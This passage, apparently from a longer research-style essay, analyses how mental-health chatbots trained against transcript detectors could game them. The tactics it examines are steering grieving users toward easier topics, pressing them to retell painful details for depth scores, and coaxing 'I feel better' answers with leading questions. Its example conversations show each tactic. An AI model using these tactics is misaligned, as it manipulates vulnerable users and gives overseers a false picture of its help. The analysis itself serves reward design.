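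Users don't always notice when a chatbot redirects them. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the respondents about refusals. Some refusals were blunt, such as a message that the chatbot couldn't help. In soft refusals, the chatbot kept talking but steered the user to a different topic. One user found soft refusals gentler for newcomers but "camouflaged", and came to prefer blunt ones because she could at least tell what was happening. A professional worried that someone given only a crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them".

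These are a few people's accounts, and the survey's scenarios came mostly from online complaints, but they suggest that smoothing can harm users in a way no detector score would measure. After a blunt refusal, a user can rephrase the request or go elsewhere, as one interviewee did by switching to another chatbot, but a user who doesn't notice the deflection has less reason to do either.

### Signals that could expose the drift

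A developer could also compare each reply with the user's first disclosure. With a cut-off of 0.70, this check would flag the smoothed conversation at the third reply. The developer couldn't simply use the first message, which may just be a greeting, and would have to update the reference point when the user discloses something more important. The check would still miss all deflections that stay on the subject. A chatbot could also keep the distance small by mentioning the father in every reply, for example by suggesting that he would have wanted the user to relax with a good comedy. The check would also raise false alarms when users choose to change the subject, as in the *EMPATH* scenario.

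Another approach is to list the concerns a user has stated and calculate the share that the chatbot takes up:

share taken up = (concerns the chatbot takes up) / (concerns the user states)

The score depends almost entirely on what "takes up" means. The grieving user's first message contains three concerns: the death, the sleeplessness and the missed call. If a mention is enough, the smoothed conversation scores 3 out of 3, because the first reply mentions them all, and the engaging conversation scores 2 out of 3, because the chatbot never mentions sleep. If the chatbot has to ask or offer something specific about a concern, the smoothed conversation scores only 1 out of 3, because the chatbot does this only for sleep. The engaging conversation then scores 1 or 2, depending on whether talking about the call also counts as talking about the death.

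Even the strict rule may therefore fail to separate the two. Giving more weight to the concern that seems to trouble the user most, here the call, would help, but a judge would have to infer which concern that is. If later messages count, the share also gives a chatbot an incentive to keep the user talking about television, because drawing out new concerns, such as the argument at Christmas, would give it more to take up.

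A judge could also record who changed the topic. In the smoothed conversation, the user is the first to mention television and comedies, so a judge that relies on first mention would label the user as the one who changed the subject. A better rule would be based on what prompted the mention, since the user brought up television only because the chatbot had asked about the hour before bed.

Jefferson's steps suggest a more difficult case. People with a trouble often mention a side matter themselves, and a listener can make it the topic by responding to it. A chatbot could wait for such remarks. If the user wrote "I keep going over that call, and the dog keeps waking me up too", it could ask about the dog. When a message contains both the trouble and something easier, the judge would have to consider which part the chatbot responds to. Choosing the easier part nearly every time over many conversations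 would be a sign of deflection, even though each choice might look reasonable on its own.

Another sign of deflection is that the user returns to the problem later. In the openly deflecting conversation, the user answered a question about the summer with "I just feel bad about the call". This is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot had moved on too early, and it doesn't depend on an embedding or on a judge's idea of a topic. If the user doesn't return to the problem, that is much weaker evidence that the chatbot handled it well, because the user may feel better, may have given up, or may have closed the app. If developers penalised returns during training, a model could lower the penalty by helping, but also by making the side topic more absorbing or ending the conversation sooner. Checking whether the user raises the problem again on another day is probably more informative, provided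 that they come back and still trust the chatbot enough to mention it.

An evasive reply has to do more to pass any of the four signals than to pass a turn-to-turn score, and developers could use several signals together. These assessments are based on how the signals work, not on experiments in which a model was trained against them.

### When moving on is good care

One objection is that considerate listeners often do what these signals would penalise. Someone who has been awake until three every night may need a better evening routine, and the gradual shift to that topic could have been kind.

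Some evidence from users supports this. One of Tang and colleagues' interviewees had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had been right and wished he had listened sooner. In the survey, users and professionals rated the likely long-term effects of refusals a little higher than the short-term effects (4.07 versus 3.49 on a seven-point scale). These ratings were opinions about scenarios, not measured outcomes. Another interviewee came to understand why the chatbot had refused, but still felt that nobody could help.

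Clinicians don't have a simple rule either. According to the October audit, it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. The audit describes dropping the subject of outside help after one refusal as hard to justify, but Gemini 3.7 Flash, which kept repeating its referral, asked about the user's safety in only 2% of the replies it gave while the user was refusing help.

The case for changing the subject also depends on what is troubling the user. It is weaker for suicidal thoughts, since Judd and colleagues cite research which found that asking about suicide does not induce such thoughts and may reduce them. They also cite a review in which treatments that addressed suicide directly worked better than those that avoided it. An evening of comedy after a bereavement is less risky, and the user can still bring up the call the next day.

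A chatbot can often find out whether a user wants to change the subject by asking. "We could talk about the call, or leave it for tonight and find you something to watch" gives the user a choice and records it in the transcript. A judge could then treat a change of subject after a real choice differently from one the chatbot brought about through a series of questions. The judge would also need to check the wording, because a model under the same training pressure could learn to ask leading questions like "Shall we leave that for tonight?", and a tired person will usually agree.

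## Drawing out disclosure to raise a depth score

A chatbot that drifts from talking about a death to talking about bedtime and television may still fail the disclosure-depth detector, because those topics give users little reason to write anything personal. To pass that detector too, a chatbot could keep the user talking about what troubles them and ask questions whose answers score highly. If the user reveals a great deal without working through any of it, the result is displayed disclosure.

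### The same morning, told twice

The grieving user opens with the same message about the death, the sleeplessness and the missed call. This time the chatbot replies that it sounds devastating and asks for a full description of the morning the user heard the news. The user writes, "My sister rang at six. I was making coffee. She said he'd died in the night, and I just stood there."

The chatbot asks what the user felt while standing there, and whether it was closer to guilt or shame. The user answers, "Guilt. I felt sick with it. I let him down and I hate myself for that." The chatbot says it understands completely and asks to hear about that morning again, from the beginning. The user writes, "I was making coffee, she rang, he was gone. I should have called. I hate myself."

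Under the rule from *Beyond Small Talk*, which scores a message from 0 to 3, these three messages would probably get 2, 3 and 3. Their average is 2.67, slightly above the engaging conversation's 2.5. The topic-shift detector has nothing to flag, since every reply is about the death, and no message looks like a compliance reply. Yet the user ends with the thought they started with and a harsher opinion of themselves. (Suppose they also lie awake until three again, though a real user might feel better for having told someone.)

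| The chatbot asks for | The user adds | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| More detail | Times, places, family facts | Shallow information becomes deep |
| Stronger feeling words | "Sick with guilt" instead of "bad" | A shallow feeling becomes deep |
| A judgement of oneself | "I let him down" | Adds a deep thought |
| A retelling | The same facts and feelings | Earns the same score again if the judge rates each message separately |

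The rule doesn't count words, but a longer message is more likely to include a second deep kind of disclosure. A chatbot could also make up something to confide, such as a story about someone who never forgave himself, to encourage the user to confide in return.

The engaging chatbot also asked a probing question, but it then suggested why the missed call hurt so much, and the user thought of telling their sister. A depth score doesn't count either step.

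### How the scoring formula changes the incentive

Displayed disclosure tends to upset people, which lowers the chatbot's reward if that reward includes a calm score. Suppose the calm score is 0.40 in this conversation and 0.60 in the engaging one, and the developer adds a weighted bonus equal to average depth divided by 3. The bonus before weighting is 0.89 here and 0.83 there, so displayed disclosure gets the higher reward only if the weight on depth exceeds 3.6. If the developer rewards depth alone, displayed disclosure gets the higher reward at any positive weight.

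A cut-off gives the chatbot an easier way to pass. If the detector flags conversations with an average depth below 1.5, one message scoring 3 can make up for one scoring 0. The chatbot could ask about the user's worst moment, get a painful answer, and then steer the user to a comedy series, getting an "ok, thanks" in reply. The average would be exactly 1.5, so the conversation would pass, and its last message would be calm. The compliance-reply detector would still flag it because half the user's replies show withdrawal, but a second painful answer would lower that share to a third.

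Averaging also penalises good endings. If the user in the engaging conversation added "Goodnight, I'll ring her tomorrow" and the judge scored it 0, the average would fall from 2.5 to 1.67. The chatbot could avoid this by asking another question instead of saying goodnight. Scoring only the deepest message would remove that incentive, but would reward pressing for one extreme disclosure. Adding up the scores would reward long conversations.

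### Does telling help by itself?

Psychologists have tested disclosure in randomised experiments since 1986, mostly by having people write about an upsetting experience for 15 to 20 minutes on several days while a control group writes about something neutral. Frattaroli (2006), in *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators*, combined 146 such studies with 10,994 participants. The average effect, as a correlation, was 0.075 across all outcomes and 0.056 for psychological health. If half of all participants improved, a correlation of 0.075 would mean that 54% of the disclosure group improved, compared with 46% of the control group.

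That is a real benefit from something that costs almost nothing, and the effect on distress was larger, at 0.102. But the benefit was smaller in studies that followed people for at least a month (0.035 for psychological health, against 0.110 for shorter follow-ups). In one trial cited by Frattaroli that is especially close to the running example, widowed people who wrote about their loss did no better than controls. Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects* counts three meta-analyses that support writing about emotions and three that found no effect.

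Disclosure's correlation with participants having a positive attitude to the exercise was 0.270, nearly five times its correlation with psychological health. A developer who checked a depth reward against users' ratings might therefore conclude that it was working well when it had done little to relieve their distress.

Some evidence suggests that people benefit from making sense of an event as well as from expressing feelings about it. In the first experiment, by James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall, some students wrote only about the facts of a trauma, some only about their emotions, and some about both. Only those who wrote about both made fewer visits to the doctor for illness afterwards. Pennebaker later pooled five studies and found that the people who benefited most had used more and more words for causes ("because") and insight ("know") as they wrote. People who did not benefit showed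 no such increase.

Other results give less support to the claim that processing matters more than telling. In one experiment, people who wrote about an invented trauma also went to the doctor less. Only 4% of the studies Frattaroli reviewed gave instructions designed to promote insight, and these did no better than the rest. One researcher she quotes said that "no one really knows why" writing helps. The claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that the average benefit is small.

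A user becoming upset doesn't prove failure either. *Therapeutic Writing Interventions for Adults With Chronic Pain* describes several studies in which writing caused an initial increase in negative feelings that usually faded within three or four months. Lasting gains were limited or absent, though writing exercises that combined emotional expression with reappraisal looked more promising.

### When someone else leads the telling

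A chatbot asking for one more detail is closer to psychological debriefing than to writing alone, where people decide what to reveal and when to stop. In debriefing, a practitioner leads someone through a recent traumatic event, usually in one session. Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, reviewed the randomised trials and found no evidence that a single individual session prevents PTSD or reduces depression or anxiety. They concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop. In one trial they reviewed, the odds of having PTSD after a year were 2.5 times as high with debriefing as without it, although the plausible range was wide (1.2 to 5.1).

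*Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006), a Dutch trial, tested the emotional and educational parts of debriefing separately. It assigned 236 adult survivors of a recent trauma to one of three groups. One group reconstructed the event and the emotions that went with it, another received information about symptoms, and a third had no debriefing. Symptoms fell in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. But among people who were highly agitated at the start, those who received emotional debriefing had more PTSD symptoms after six weeks than those who had no debriefing.

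*Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work, includes four controlled studies with a significant benefit and one with significant harm, but found no consistent benefit overall. *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth* lists six trials with women who had given birth, of which only the two smallest found a benefit. According to *Leveraging the Single-Session Intervention approach to address psychological distress*, trials with the longest follow-up were more likely to find harm.

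*Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* suggests one explanation, which is that most people recover from a trauma without treatment and going over it repeatedly may interfere with their recovery. Debriefing differs from a chatbot conversation in many ways, and the bereaved user's father died months ago. Still, these trials are a reason to doubt that describing the worst moment in full is enough to make a single conversation helpful.

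### Going over the same problem with a friend

*Co-rumination* is talking excessively with a friend about problems. *Problem Talk in Adolescence* lists its features: the friends discuss problems at length, go back over them, speculate about them, encourage each other to continue, and dwell on negative feelings. Apart from the speculation, this fairly describes what the chatbot does in the displayed-disclosure conversation.

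Lind and Gibb (2026), in *Co-Rumination with Peers Predicts Risk for Depression in Offspring*, followed 214 children, aged 8 to 14 at the start, for two years. About half had mothers with a history of major depression. Among those children, each additional point on a five-point co-rumination scale was associated with an 85% higher rate of becoming depressed. Co-rumination did not predict depression in the other children.

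Only 16 children became depressed during the study, 11 of them in the higher-risk group, so the estimate is imprecise. Lind and Gibb also say their findings don't establish a cause. Among the children of depressed mothers, those who co-ruminated more already had more symptoms at the start, and unhappy children may have more problems to discuss.

Co-rumination is also associated with closer friendships. *Co-rumination buffers the link between social anxiety and depressive symptoms* reports that co-rumination weakened that link in early adolescence. The amount may matter, since *Co-Rumination as a Moderator Between Best-Friend Support and Adolescent Psychological Distress* (van der Mey-Baijens, Vuijk and colleagues, 2025) found that a best friend's support worsened perceived stress only when co-rumination was very high.

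*Effectiveness of a blended school-based mindfulness program for the prevention of co-rumination* cites research in which negative feelings rose during such conversations between friends, particularly when neither friend tried to move on to distraction or problem-solving. A topic-shift detector would penalise the distraction, and a depth detector would probably penalise both. A chatbot trained against the two detectors could therefore lose reward for moves that may keep a conversation about a problem from becoming co-rumination.

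### How often models already probe too far

How easily a model would learn this kind of probing depends partly on how often ordinary models already press people to say more. Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, to count seven behaviours that can be harmless in everyday conversation but unhelpful in a crisis. Seven simulated people, who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, each asked four models for help, making 28 conversations of up to ten turns per speaker. The seven people had five psychological profiles, because one pair differed only in gender and another only in age.

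| Behaviour, average per conversation | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Medium | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to understand without showing it | 0 | 0.57 | 2.71 | 0 |
| Asks for or asserts trust too early | 1.43 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
| Offers generic reassurance | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Offers solutions before exploring the situation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 4.29 | 0.71 |
| Moves past a disclosed emotion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
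| Probes or pushes on when the user is winding down | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Takes over work that belongs to the user | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Unjustified claims of understanding, like the chatbot's "I understand completely", were common only in Mistral Medium. Across all 28 conversations, the models probed about three times after the user had begun to wind down. More typically, they talked too much, producing 1.8 to 3.3 words for every word from the user, and offered solutions too soon.

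A reward for depth might therefore improve such models at first, because they would have to hold back their advice and ask about the person's situation to earn it. They would start to probe too much later, if training kept rewarding deeper answers after the useful questions had run out. This is an inference, because Fonseca and colleagues did not train any model. However, another model did learn to ask needless clarifying questions when it was trained on a judge's score.

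The low count for probing may not hold for real users. The conversations were short and all concerned the same kind of crisis, no second rater checked the counts, and all four models are now old. The simulated users' inferred stress and mood did not differ reliably between the models, even though the models behaved very differently. With only seven simulated users, the study could easily have missed a difference, but a mood score still might not reveal poor conduct.

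### Signals that distinguish telling from working through

A judge could record whether the user began a disclosure or the chatbot asked for it. In the displayed-disclosure conversation, everything the user says after the first message answers a request. But the user is also answering a request at the best moment in the engaging conversation, when they say they were no longer angry. Prompts can help people who would otherwise say little. In Frattaroli's analysis, studies that gave writers directed questions or examples had an average effect of 0.094 on psychological health, compared with 0.011 for studies that did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which asked roughly four questions for every time it reflected something back to the user, got the highest rating for crisis skills from Fonseca and colleagues' judge.

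A penalty for prompted disclosure would also be easy to evade. The chatbot could replace its questions with remarks like "There's often one moment people can't stop seeing", and most users would respond by describing that moment. A judge that looked only for questions would count the disclosure as spontaneous.

Repetition is easier to detect, since a retelling's embedding will be close to that of the first telling. The chatbot could respond by asking for fresh details, such as what the kitchen looked like or what the sister said next, which would make each answer different without adding meaning. Developers could instead look for an increase in causal and insight words, as Pennebaker did. *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits* links changes in people's language to the benefits of writing after a heart attack. But if the chatbot asks "Why do you think you didn't call?",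 the user may write "Because I'm selfish", which contains a causal word but no insight.

Repetition can also be useful. Exposure therapy, a treatment for phobias and PTSD, has people confront a distressing memory repeatedly until it upsets them less. Frattaroli considered whether disclosure works in the same way, but the average effect of disclosure on post-traumatic symptoms was only 0.032, which could be due to chance. A detector that penalised every retelling might still discourage a technique that trained therapists use deliberately, over many sessions and with the patient's agreement.

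A changed view of the event is harder to fake than a new detail. A judge could compare the user's beliefs at the start and end about who was responsible, what the event meant and what they can do now. In the engaging conversation, the user goes from "I should have called" to considering a talk with their sister. In the other, the user goes from regret to self-hatred, so the judge would also have to assess whether the change is for the better.

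Once the reward favours kinder views, the chatbot can supply one by asking a leading question such as "Your father knew you loved him, didn't he?", which will often get a yes. The judge could give credit only for a view that users put in their own words and then use, for example to decide what to do. That would be harder to game, though a chatbot could lead users to a decision too. It would also give no credit for helping people whose view of a death is already accurate and who need company more than a new interpretation.

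The remaining signal is whether the user was free to stop. The judge can check the transcript for whether the chatbot offered a choice and how it responded when the user hesitated. If the user writes "I'd rather not go into it", the next reply should not ask about it again. A model could pass a crude version of this check by prefacing every question with permission not to answer, as in "You don't have to answer, but what was the last thing he said to you?" It could also ask questions so absorbing that the user never hesitates, which would keep the judge from seeing how it responds to hesitation.

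This signal conflicts with the compliance-reply detector. When the simulated daycare worker in Chai and colleagues' study wrote "Never mind", she was hurt, and the counsellor needed to find out why. A chatbot that treated her words only as a wish to stop would leave the rupture unrepaired. It could ask whether it had misunderstood her, which keeps the question about the conversation and doesn't require her to reveal more. A judge would have to distinguish that question from a request for more disclosure, and a model could learn to disguise such requests as checks for misunderstanding.

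### The risk to vulnerable users

The average effects of disclosure are close to zero or slightly positive, but a minority of people may still be harmed. In the Dutch trial, emotional debriefing was followed by more symptoms only in people who were highly agitated beforehand. Frattaroli also cites a small trial in which men receiving treatment for PTSD made more visits to the doctor after disclosing. A developer who compared average outcomes before and after adding a depth reward could easily miss such effects, and it is hard to tell from a text chat how agitated a user is.

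Pressure is also harmful because, as Fonseca and colleagues warn, losing boundaries in a conversation can repeat the loss of control that someone in a crisis is already experiencing. A person who has revealed more than they intended can't take it back, and may be less willing to seek help next time. If they close the app at three in the morning feeling worse, there may be nobody to notice, whereas a therapist could slow down, end the session gently and arrange to meet again.

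None of this is a reason to avoid direct questions about suicide. A safety question is about present danger and leads to a next step. The chatbot can ask it without making the user describe the worst moment of their life, even though that description would earn a higher depth score.

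## Prompting users to say they feel better

The compliance-reply detector flags "ok, thanks", so a chatbot can avoid the flag by getting the user to write something warmer. It can ask whether the user feels better, wording the question so that "yes" is the easy answer. Many users will say yes, and the conversation will end with a statement of relief. This solicited relief is weak evidence of whether the user's distress has changed.

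### A warmer ending to the same conversation

The grieving user opens with the same message about the death, the sleeplessness and the missed call. This time the chatbot replies that guilt is a sign of love, suggests two minutes of slow breathing, and says most people feel lighter afterward. The user writes, "Ok, I did that. It was nice to stop for a bit." The chatbot asks, "You're feeling a little calmer now, aren't you?" and the user answers, "Yes, I think I'm a little calmer."

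The chatbot praises the user's courage and asks them to rate how much the conversation has helped, from 1 to 10. The user writes, "I'd say a 7. You've been very kind." The chatbot says that the user arrived full of blame and has begun to let go of it, and that it is so glad it could help. It then asks whether the user is ready to sleep. The user writes, "Yes, I feel much better now. Thank you so much for listening."

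Neither of them has mentioned the call since the first message. (Suppose again that the user lies awake until three.)

A detector that counts words or looks for stock phrases would flag none of these replies. Chai and colleagues' rule for the end of a rupture might not help either, because it looks for the content the counsellor asked for, and here the user provides the feeling the chatbot asked for. The disclosure-depth detector would probably still flag the conversation, since the user's later messages contain only shallow feelings.

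The compliance-reply detector increases the reward for this kind of prompting. Suppose "ok, thanks" gets a calm score of 0.80 and "I feel much better now" gets 0.90. Without the detector, the warmer ending scores 0.10 higher. If the detector flags "ok, thanks" and subtracts 0.5, that reply scores only 0.30, and the difference grows to 0.60.

The chatbot used four forms of prompting:

| Form | Chatbot's wording | Why "no" is harder | More neutral wording |
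|---|---|---|---|
| Leading question | "You're feeling a little calmer now, aren't you?" | The user has to contradict the chatbot | "How do you feel compared with when you first wrote?" |
| Rating just after praise | "That took courage. How much has this helped, from 1 to 10?" | A low number seems ungrateful, and the scale has no place for "it made things worse" | The same request before any praise, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better" |
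| Summary that presumes progress | "You came here full of blame, and you've begun to let go of it" | The user has to reject an account of the whole conversation | "You told me about the call. Has anything about it changed for you?" |
| Closing that makes disagreement awkward | "I'm so glad I could help. Are you ready to sleep?" | The question is about sleep, so the user has to reopen the conversation to object | "We can stop here or go back to the call" |

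People say all these things out of kindness, so a model probably produces them occasionally before this training, which could then make them more common. If the training uses simulated users, the result also depends on how readily the language model playing them agrees with a leading question.

### How wording changes what patients report

Medical visits are a good place to study the effect of wording, because researchers can find out beforehand what patients want to say. Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, studied 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, with 224 patients who had acute conditions. The patients listed their concerns before the visit. Each doctor saw four patients as usual, then asked later patients one of two questions, assigned at random. The questions were "Is there anything else you want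 to address in the visit today?" and the same question with "something" in place of "anything".

Compared with ordinary visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns (those that patients had listed but the visit did not address). The "anything" question had no clear effect. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a US government summary of the trial. Neither question led patients to raise more unlisted concerns, so "something" seems to have brought out existing worries without creating new ones.

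This is likely because "any" usually goes with a negative. People say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", so a question with "any" suggests that the expected answer is no.

A British study did not find the same effect. In *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, Leydon, Stuart and colleagues randomly assigned 21 general practitioners to ask about "any" other concerns, ask about "some" other concerns, or consult as usual. Among their 320 patients, the choice of word made no apparent difference. However, only 9 of the 252 patients with complete answers left without raising a concern they had planned to discuss, so better wording could have helped very few of them. The doctors also had a particular interest in communication, and many patients brought up further concerns without being asked.

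Together, the studies suggest that a single word can change what people report, but has less effect when they are already speaking freely. Neither study asked patients whether they felt better. By analogy, "Is there anything still bothering you?" might get a "no" from some users who are still bothered, but these results can't show how many.

People can disagree when asked a leading question. In one consultation from *Agenda Setting in Outpatient Consultation of Older Adults With Long‐COVID*, a doctor opens with "Everything's good?" and the patient answers, "I wish".

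### Demand characteristics

People also respond to what they think the other person hopes to hear. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) uses the term *demand characteristics* for the cues that convey an experimenter's hypothesis to participants. It argues that participants want the study to succeed and therefore try to be a "good subject".

His own demonstrations were informal, with three or four people per group, but they show how far this cooperation can go. Acquaintances asked to do five push-ups as a favour typically replied "Why?", while similar people who were first asked to take part in an experiment typically replied "Where?" In another test, volunteers were given about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and were not told when they would finish. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours, before the volunteers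 did. Volunteers generally continued for hours even when their instructions told them to tear up every finished sheet.

Two of Orne's observations apply closely to solicited relief. He points out that people who take the same test before and after a treatment can tell that the researcher expects a change. A chatbot that asks for a mood rating at the start and end of a conversation gives users the same cue. Orne also describes a researcher who has deceived a participant and asks afterwards, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and neither of them pursues the matter, because a different answer would spoil the data. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance". The grieving user may similarly go along with the chatbot's summary because a "yes" lets the conversation end pleasantly.

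Orne thought that people mostly respond to these cues without realising it, so a user who says they feel better when prompted isn't necessarily lying. Expectations can also change how people actually feel. The grieving user may have become calmer for a few minutes after agreeing that they were calmer, but that would not settle their guilt about the call.

He also suspected that cues have the strongest effect when they are clear but not obvious, because people who notice what an experimenter wants may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. If the same is true of chatbot users, they would say they feel better more often after a hint than after a blunt question. A judge would probably also find hints harder to detect, so training could favour subtle prompting for both reasons.

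### What clients hide from therapists

Therapy clients sometimes mislead their therapists about their progress without any prompting. In a survey of 547 clients described in Refinery29's *We're Lying & Keeping Secrets From Our Therapists*, 93% said they had lied to their therapist about at least one of 58 topics. The most common lie, told by 54%, was about how bad they felt. Clients also commonly pretended that therapy was effective, and those who lied about therapy often did so to be polite or to avoid upsetting the therapist. TIME reports that 61% gave embarrassment as the main reason for their dishonesty.

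These figures cover everything clients had ever told their therapists, so they don't mean that half of all statements of relief are false. People may also be more honest with a chatbot, since they have less reason to protect its feelings.

Users may also say they feel better because they fear what will happen if they don't. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Of these clients, 70% feared practical consequences, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller. According to the article, such clients may seem cooperative and even complete a safety plan. A user who expects a chatbot to keep repeating a helpline number, or to alert someone, has a similar reason to write "I feel better now".

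People who are getting worse may also be more likely to hide how they feel. In *Deterioration in mental health*, patients described hiding their symptoms from others as part of their decline. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, a study of TikTok posts, one woman said she always lied to her therapist "so she thinks I'm getting better", and now felt that her true feelings would never come out. A chatbot that makes it easy for users to say they feel better could therefore be most misleading about those who most need help.

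### Pressure on recovery scores

Human-run services that depend on patients' answers have been accused of influencing those answers. In a survey of 650 people working in England's public talking-therapy programme, conducted by psychotherapist and researcher Elizabeth Cotton, 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data about patients' progress (British Sociological Association, 2021). Cotton said managers encouraged some therapists to coach patients to answer positively about the service, and to repeat questionnaires until the answers were positive.

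The survey collected allegations without auditing any records, and staff with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. In *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021), the NHS's national mental health director says that patients give their views on the service outside treatment sessions, when the therapist isn't present.

That reply doesn't directly address symptom questionnaires, which practitioners sometimes go through with patients by telephone. *Using routine outcome measures as clinical process tools* examined recordings of telephone sessions with 11 patients and 11 practitioners, mostly from the same programme, and found that the practitioners worded the questions inconsistently, though this isn't evidence of manipulation. Even a small change in an answer can matter. *How and Why the Choice of Success Criteria Can Impact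 Therapy Service Delivery* explains that a patient whose score on a standard depression questionnaire falls from 10 to 9 can count as recovered if their anxiety score is also low enough.

Gillian Proctor, who led interviews with 15 of the programme's counsellors, told BACP, a professional body for counsellors, that clients "have to become compliant clients to make the numbers work". Rewarding a chatbot when users say they feel better could put similar pressure on those users, even if no developer wanted that.

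### When a post ends in relief

A model that judges distress may give too much weight to a positive ending. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 9,587 judgments from 321 people on 1,198 Reddit posts from six communities, including forums for veterans, fathers and non-binary people. Raters chose between no distress, mild distress, and moderate or worse distress. The paper compared language models' ratings with the combined judgment of raters who shared the forum community's identity.

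In one post, a non-binary person describes coming out to their parents. They had worried for weeks and wondered, "Am I throwing my life away?" The post ends with relief that it went well. Community raters judged the distress mild. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, chose "none" because the distress was temporary and now resolved. It chose "none" again when its instructions included examples rated by community members.

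The model's answer is defensible because the relief was probably real and the rating instructions allowed people to disregard fleeting distress. Community raters sometimes discounted past distress too. When a veteran described an earlier suicide attempt followed by a stable period on medication, veterans chose "none" while outsiders chose "moderate or worse". But the non-binary person felt relieved because of how their parents had reacted, whereas the grieving user expressed relief because a chatbot asked for it. A judge that considers only whether the user now feels better would treat the two cases alike.

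In this study, the open-weight models mostly overestimated distress and the other models varied, so underestimation was not the usual error. The table shows how often each rating was higher or lower than the community's.

| Rater | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 (open-weight) | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3 (open-weight) | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3 (open-weight) | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
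| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |
| People outside the community | 18% | 19% |

For another post about coming out to parents, the community chose "none" and a model chose "moderate or worse". The researchers deliberately included many emotional posts, which inflated the rate of overestimation, but overestimation was still the open-weight models' main error in a random sample.

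A judge that usually overestimates distress could still reward a chatbot for prompting users to say they feel better, because training reinforces whatever the judge scores as calm, including its occasional mistakes. Aquilina and colleagues also found that models often based a high rating on one emotional phrase, such as "I lost all hope", and gave less weight to the rest of the post. If "I feel much better" lowers ratings in a similar way, a chatbot could raise its reward by getting users to say it. The study didn't test this, and its models rated single posts that no chatbot had influenced.

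### Testing a statement of relief

A user's report of feeling better is more convincing when the chatbot didn't prompt it. A judge could give less credit when the chatbot's previous message asked whether the user felt better or assumed they did. But in the example, the chatbot had said earlier that the breathing exercise leaves most people feeling lighter. A chatbot that relied only on such earlier remarks would pass this check. Checking the whole conversation would catch them, but would also penalise a chatbot for honestly explaining what an exercise is for.

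A judge could also look for something that has changed. "I feel much better now" gives no reason, whereas "I might tell my sister", from the engaging conversation, is a new step, even though that user never claims to feel better. The chatbot could suggest a change, as it did when it said the user had begun to let go of blame, and then get the user to repeat it. Giving credit only for changes that the user mentions first would make this harder, but it would be unfair to people who feel better simply because they felt heard.

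The developer could also test whether users still report relief when asked a neutral question. Randomly chosen users would see a question with fixed wording, such as "Compared with when you started, do you feel better, worse or about the same?", in place of the chatbot's own. Suppose 80% of users say they feel better when the chatbot asks, and 50% do when they get the fixed question. The 30-percentage-point difference is an estimate of the effect of the chatbot's question, though it doesn't show which users were merely being polite. Some of the 50% may also be answering politely, because the chatbot's earlier praise and suggestions can still influence them. Asking again a few days later would reduce that influence.

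The judge should also consider how easily the user could have said they felt no better. Some questions even invite that answer. "Is there something about the call that still bothers you?" makes it easy to mention a remaining worry, so "No, I feel all right about it now" is stronger evidence of improvement than agreement with a leading question. The trial by Heritage and colleagues gives some evidence that such questions needn't create new worries, although its findings on medical concerns may not apply to grief.

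If the chatbot responds to a "no" by offering another exercise and asking again until the user says yes, the final answer is weak evidence that the user feels better. A judge could count only the first answer, but a model could then learn to wait until a "yes" was likely before asking. It could also learn to write "It's fine to say no" before a leading question, as it could before a request for disclosure.

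No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot against any of these tests.

### Why a chatbot should still ask

Penalising every question about how the user feels would prevent much of this prompting, but it would also remove a useful part of care. NHS England's *Service standards* explain that regular symptom measures can help a therapist notice problems such as suicidal thoughts, and that people value seeing how their scores change. A chatbot that never asked the grieving user how they felt might not find out that the breathing exercise hadn't helped.

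People's answers can be informative too. *Single-Item Patient-Rated Helpfulness and Improvement as an Alternative to Standardized Questionnaires* found that patients' ratings of their own improvement were associated with changes in their anxiety and depression scores, with medium to very large effects. Patients supplied both measures, so a wish to please could have affected both. The ratings also followed a course of treatment, so the study provides little evidence about a remark at the end of one chat.

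It may be better to let the chatbot ask whether the user feels better but leave the answer out of the reward. If the calm score ignored any statement of relief that the chatbot had prompted, a leading question would no longer raise the score directly. But the chatbot would then have no incentive to ask, so the developer might reward neutral questions and good responses to a "no", such as going back to the missed call. The developer would need to check that reward too, because a model could learn to invite small complaints that are easy to resolve, such as by asking whether its messages are too long.

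## Combining transcript signals

Smoothed deflection and solicited relief tend to score poorly on disclosure depth, and displayed disclosure tends to score poorly on calmness. A developer might therefore include every signal in the reward, so that a model that games one signal loses credit on another. Whether this works depends on how often the signals are wrong about the same conversations and on how the developer combines them.

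### Shared errors

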